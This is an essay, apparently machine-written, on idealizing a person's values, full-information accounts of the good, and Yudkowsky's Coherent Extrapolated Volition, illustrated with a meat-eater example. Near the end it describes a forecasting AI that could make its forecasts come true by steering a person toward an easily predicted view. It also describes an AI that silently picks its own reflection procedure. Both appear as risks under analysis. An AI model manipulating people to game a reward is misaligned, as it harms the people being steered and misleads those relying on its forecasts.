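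As far as anyone knows, people don't store their values separately from the rest of their psychology. A meat-eater might have a taste for chicken, a dislike of cruelty, a principle she half accepts, and various habits for weighing these against each other. Idealizing her means changing some of them. Nobody can check that the process preserved her values, because on the idealizing view her values are whatever the process produces.

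Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but altruists regularly become egoists after reading it. Before reading it, the meat-eater might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. A predictor could be certain that the novel would make her an egoist and still not know whether her idealization should include reading it.

One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content, as when a hypnotist can make someone believe anything. By this test, most people's love of the town they grew up in would count as brainwashing, because they would have loved a different town had they grown up there, but few would call it that. The novel passes the test, because its effect depends on what it says.

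Idealization may also produce someone the original person can't understand. In one thought experiment, a man gets a brain the size of a galaxy. His enlarged self wants to fill the world with light moving among tiny mirrors, computing something he can't explain to the original man. The original man would rather create happy puppies, which his enlarged self warns would be a terrible mistake. The enlarged self may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien with the same childhood memories. Under Yudkowsky's rule about distance, an AI wouldn't build the mirrors merely because the enlarged self wanted them. But it would take warnings from distant selves seriously, so it might not create the puppies either.

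### Living other lives in order to compare them

Philosophers had already met a version of this problem in work on what is good for a person, as opposed to what is morally right. On a *full-information account*, what is good for the meat-eater is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, writes that part of the appeal of tying her good to her own motivations in this way is that it helps explain why people normally care about their own good. This is harder to explain if their good has nothing to do with what motivates them.

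Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice would make the person into someone with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains why this makes the lives hard to compare. Someone can try licorice and peach ice cream without acquiring new tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity is choosing whether to keep the capacities she needs to appreciate the first life.

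Rosati concludes that a judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them. Norlin replies that this shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, sets out the argument through the judge's options. If she hasn't lived a life, she may lack information that only living it provides. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, her memories prevent her from experiencing the later ones as someone without those memories would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may conflict.

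The procedure is incomplete whether she remembers her earlier lives or forgets them. Suppose the meat-eater keeps her memories and lives one life as a chicken farmer and another running an animal sanctuary. She might find the farm unbearable after years at the sanctuary, but find the sanctuary sentimental if she had farmed first. Someone therefore has to choose the order, which for ten lives means choosing among 3,628,800 possibilities.

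If she forgets, the order can't influence her in this way, but someone has to combine her verdicts. Suppose in each life she reads a full description of both lives and rates them out of 100. As a farmer she gives the farm 70 and the sanctuary 20. At the sanctuary she gives the farm 30 and the sanctuary 90. The sanctuary has the higher average, 55 to 50. But the farm comes out ahead, 30 to 20, under a cautious rule that compares each life's lowest rating. Her responses are the same under both rules, so even a perfect record of them wouldn't determine which life is better for her.

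*Against utilitarianism* answers Sobel by rejecting the demand for a judge who never makes mistakes, since no method of judging lives could meet it. It also describes a proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept some imprecision, as people do when comparing ice cream flavours. One commenter suggests that two lives may be incomparable for a person if some well-informed versions of her would recommend one and others would recommend the other. A predictor that ranked one life above the other would then be wrong.

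A more modest account could avoid some of these difficulties. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, which would exclude the galaxy-sized brain. But someone must then decide how much education or medical help counts towards what she is capable of. Another option is to use only the information available in her own time, but according to *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb objected that what is good for her would then depend on the science of her day.

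Removing a person's limits may also make her stop caring about some things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The meat-eater may love her own dog as much as she does partly because she can't keep a billion other dogs in mind. If she could, she might come to love them all, or she might lose her special attachment to her own. Either change would be a fact about her enlarged mind, and it isn't obvious that it would reveal what she had valued all along.

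### Letting the person choose the procedure

One answer is to let the meat-eater decide how to idealize herself. Yudkowsky includes something like this in CEV, which extrapolates people's volitions in the way they would want. But her present attitudes may not settle how she should be idealized. She might think on Monday that nobody understands factory farming until they have visited a slaughterhouse, then on Tuesday that strong emotions distort moral judgment, and prefer to decide from written evidence.

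Even if she firmly preferred one procedure, that preference might be mistaken. Suppose she favours a procedure that gives priority to consistency, and then learns that it would make her stop caring more about her own dog than about a stranger's. She could accept this result, but she could also reasonably decide that the procedure was wrong. If her present preference is final, she can't make that correction. It is also unclear why this preference should overrule her love for her dog, since she actually has both attitudes.

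Relying instead on a person's idealized attitudes to decide how to idealize her is circular, because she would have to be idealized first. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented word, pointing out that we can't ask what definition of "flongy" people would choose if they were flongier. He thinks we can start with something more definite, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and ask the improved person what wisdom is. She could then become wiser by that definition and define wisdom again, repeating this until the definition stops changing.

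Accepting a procedure if the person approves of it afterwards avoids the circle but may produce several endpoints. Suppose a meat-eater visits slaughterhouses under one procedure and comes to believe that people should judge what they have seen for themselves. Under another, she reads statistics in a quiet room and comes to believe that people should judge from a distance. She ends up approving of whichever procedure she went through, so each is a fixed point, and we can't use her approval to choose between them. Brainwashing might also pass this test if it left her grateful for it.

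Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors" or to essentially the same endpoint. He would accept any of several endpoints as long as the future was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid disaster, but less reassuring to someone who was told that the AI would act on her own values, since another acceptable starting definition could have given her different values.

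### Reasons to expect agreement

None of this shows that different procedures would lead to different values. Many disagreements depend on facts, and Yudkowsky expects people's wishes to become more similar once they know the same facts and correct their mistakes in reasoning. If the meat-eater and her friend disagree only about whether one shopper's purchases affect how many chickens a farm raises, knowing the answer would end the dispute. Resolving contradictions should also help, since people would have to give up some of their conflicting opinions.

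Shared facts can also expose disagreements. Two people might both eat chicken because they think that chickens feel nothing. On learning that chickens suffer, one stops eating them, while the other realizes that he never cared about animals and continues. How often this happens is an empirical question, and counting the disputes that facts have resolved can't settle it.

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect agreement, based on what people wish for. If two groups hate each other, each opposes the other's wish to harm it, so those wishes cancel out, while wishes for everyone's good that members of both groups share add up. An AI that acted only on shared wishes would then tend to act on the kinder ones. But he worries that perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness, and that the other 80% could then agree on rules the 20% would find terrible. Ordinary selfishness would stop the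 majority from harming themselves, but it might not protect anyone who had no vote.

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would give a stronger reason to expect convergence. If people tend to find these truths by reflecting carefully, those who start with very different moral views should end up with similar ones. A predictor might even find the meat-eater's endpoint by studying ethics, without modelling her in any detail.

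*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who uses watches to argue that idealization makes more sense for realists. People make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be right too. A realist can therefore prefer whichever procedure is best at finding the truth, while an idealizing subjectivist needs some other reason for choosing one. But realism alone doesn't imply agreement, because people might be bad at finding moral truths however long they reflected. They also have no independent record of the moral truth against which to check a procedure's results.

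Another defence of idealization relies on improving the person in small steps, each approved by the version of her that the previous step produced, rather than on where the process ends. The early steps are easy to trust. If the meat-eater had a month without work, a good library and protection from anyone trying to manipulate her, she would probably choose the next improvement better than she could today. Defenders admit that later steps are harder to trust, because once the obvious problems are fixed, she must choose between different ways of being wise.

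Even a low risk at each step adds up. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being one she should have refused, the chance that they were all sound is about 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. She could also approve of every step and still reach a view she would have rejected had someone proposed it at the start. For example, if she accepts any change that moves her views by one point, she could end up 60 points away after 60 steps.

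But her rejection at the start wouldn't prove that the steps had gone wrong. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Few people now would let that disgust decide whether the changes were good. So we can't reliably judge a long series of changes by whether the first or last self approves of it.

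### Disagreements that may survive reflection

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that there is a single volition. They criticize CEV for suggesting that moral disagreements ultimately come from misunderstandings, too little time or computing power to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They argue that people can disagree about basic values without any of them being confused, and that societies hold together because laws, courts, legislatures and everyday norms keep these disagreements under control.

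Leibo and colleagues draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that each culture has its own detailed morality, which isn't built on a core shared by all cultures. Members of a culture feel violations of the local parts of its morality as strongly as violations of the parts that other cultures share. Any agreement everyone could accept would have to be thin, if it existed at all.

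Leibo and colleagues also argue that communities accept different kinds of argument. For example, many communities reject long chains of hypotheticals when deciding what to do now, perhaps because such chains often fail and give people many chances to hide their self-interest. If they are right, "thinking better" isn't a neutral improvement that an AI could give to everyone. Two groups with unlimited time and computing power could still disagree about which arguments should change their minds.

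A defender of CEV can point out that this evidence comes from existing societies, where nobody has had anything like full information, so we can't infer from it what people would want if they did. Yudkowsky also allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, and says that the AI should then fail safely instead of inventing something. He considers it quite unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find. So the two sides disagree more about whether looking for full agreement is useful than about whether it is certain.

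One of Yudkowsky's examples shows that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on an endpoint. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers about to build a powerful AI and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist in the same position, and decide to follow that advice themselves, which leads them to extrapolate everyone's wishes. Leibo and colleagues say the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's essay the programmers accept the procedure while expecting it to lead everyone to Islam, and the atheist presumably expects something else. At least one side will be disappointed, and might then blame the procedure.

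The procedure also has to specify whether to combine people's wishes before or after reflection. A commenter in *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, argues that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates, and suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating the result. Suppose, for example, that three people are 40, 40 and 90 out of 100 confident that eating meat is wrong, and reflection takes anyone above 50 to 100 and anyone below 50 to 0. Averaging first gives about 57, which reflection then takes to 100. If they reflect first, they end up at 0, 0 and 100, so the average is about 33 and the majority is at 0. Even a predictor who knew exactly how all three people reflect could get opposite answers about what the group wants, depending on which step came first.

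### What someone has to tell the predictor

An idealization can change the meat-eater's response rule *F* itself. If someone doubled her memory or removed her tendency to get tired, she might respond differently to every later argument.

Two predictors could therefore agree about every response she would give in ordinary life but disagree about how she would respond with an enhanced mind. More records of her ordinary responses couldn't show which was right. A detailed model of her brain might help. Yudkowsky imagines approximating what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had her think for a year, or let her grow up for another fifty years. He wants to define the question so precisely that its answer is a matter of fact.

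Once someone has defined the question in this way, a good enough predictor could try to answer it. But a model of the meat-eater's brain doesn't determine which question to ask. "Insert new knowledge" might mean giving her statistics about chickens' nerves or vivid memories of standing in a crowded shed. These could change her in different ways, and perhaps lead her to different endpoints. If nobody has specified the procedure, a predictor that fails to give her idealized values isn't missing a fact about her.

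A predictor could still try many procedures and report where their results agree. Suppose a person rejects torturing animals for fun under all of 20 plausible procedures, factory farming under 15, and eating fish under ten. An AI would then have good reason to avoid the torture, some reason to avoid factory farming, and no clear guidance about fish. But these results depend on which procedures are included. If someone added ten that all involve visiting farms, and the person rejected factory farming under all ten, the share of procedures under which they reject it would rise from 75% to 83% without anyone learning more about them. Unanimity would be harder to produce this way, but one strange procedure could prevent it.

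Predicting a population may be easier than predicting one person. Yudkowsky imagines a model that predicts with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree with some proposal, but can't predict whether the meat-eater would be one of them. He wanted CEV to provide only limited emergency help, so a rough answer might be enough. But a larger population wouldn't make the prediction more accurate if the model were wrong about how extra knowledge changes people in general.

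### When a system would compute an endpoint anyway

Even if someone specified a procedure, and the endpoint it leads to influenced the meat-eater's ordinary views, a system that only had to predict her next answer would gain very little by computing that endpoint, just as it gains little by knowing a small drift. If each argument moves her a hundredth of the way to the endpoint, mistaking an endpoint of 80 for one of 70 changes the next forecast by only 0.1 points.

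The same mistake matters more to a system that plans further ahead. After 100 arguments, the two forecasts differ by 6.3 points, and after 365 by 9.7. An AI advising a company on a slaughterhouse that should last forty years would have a reason to forecast how people will feel about meat over decades.

But the company needs to know what people will actually think under the influence of advertising, habit and pressure from friends, and it gains nothing from working out what they would think otherwise. Long-range planning therefore gives a system a reason to compute where opinion is going, which may be far from where ideal reflection would take it. The two would be closer if the system expected people to go through something like the ideal procedure, for example by spending years examining their values with careful AI advisers.

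A planner may also change the views it is forecasting. Yudkowsky noticed this problem for CEV, whose decisions would help shape the future people whose values it was trying to anticipate, and he was still looking for a way to prevent an infinite loop. The danger is simpler for an ordinary planner. If it were rewarded for accurate long-range forecasts and could choose which arguments the meat-eater heard, it could make its forecast correct by steering her to whichever view was easiest to predict.

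A system has the most direct reason to compute an idealized endpoint when someone asks it to act on one. Suppose the meat-eater leaves money to a trust and instructs an AI to spend it as she would have wanted on reflection. The AI has to assume some procedure of reflection to do this. If nobody specifies one, it might take "on reflection" to mean whatever well-educated people in its training data tend to say, and she and its designers might not notice that it had chosen a procedure. It could instead show her where several procedures lead while she is still alive. She could then object for herself, though she could be mistaken.

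Whoever specifies the procedure also gains some control over the result. If the first extrapolation turned out badly, Yudkowsky would let programmers try another, for instance one that starts from an idealized typical human, but he is wary of allowing many more than three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Programmers who could choose among a thousand procedures would have about ten bits, and might well find one that led to the values they already had.
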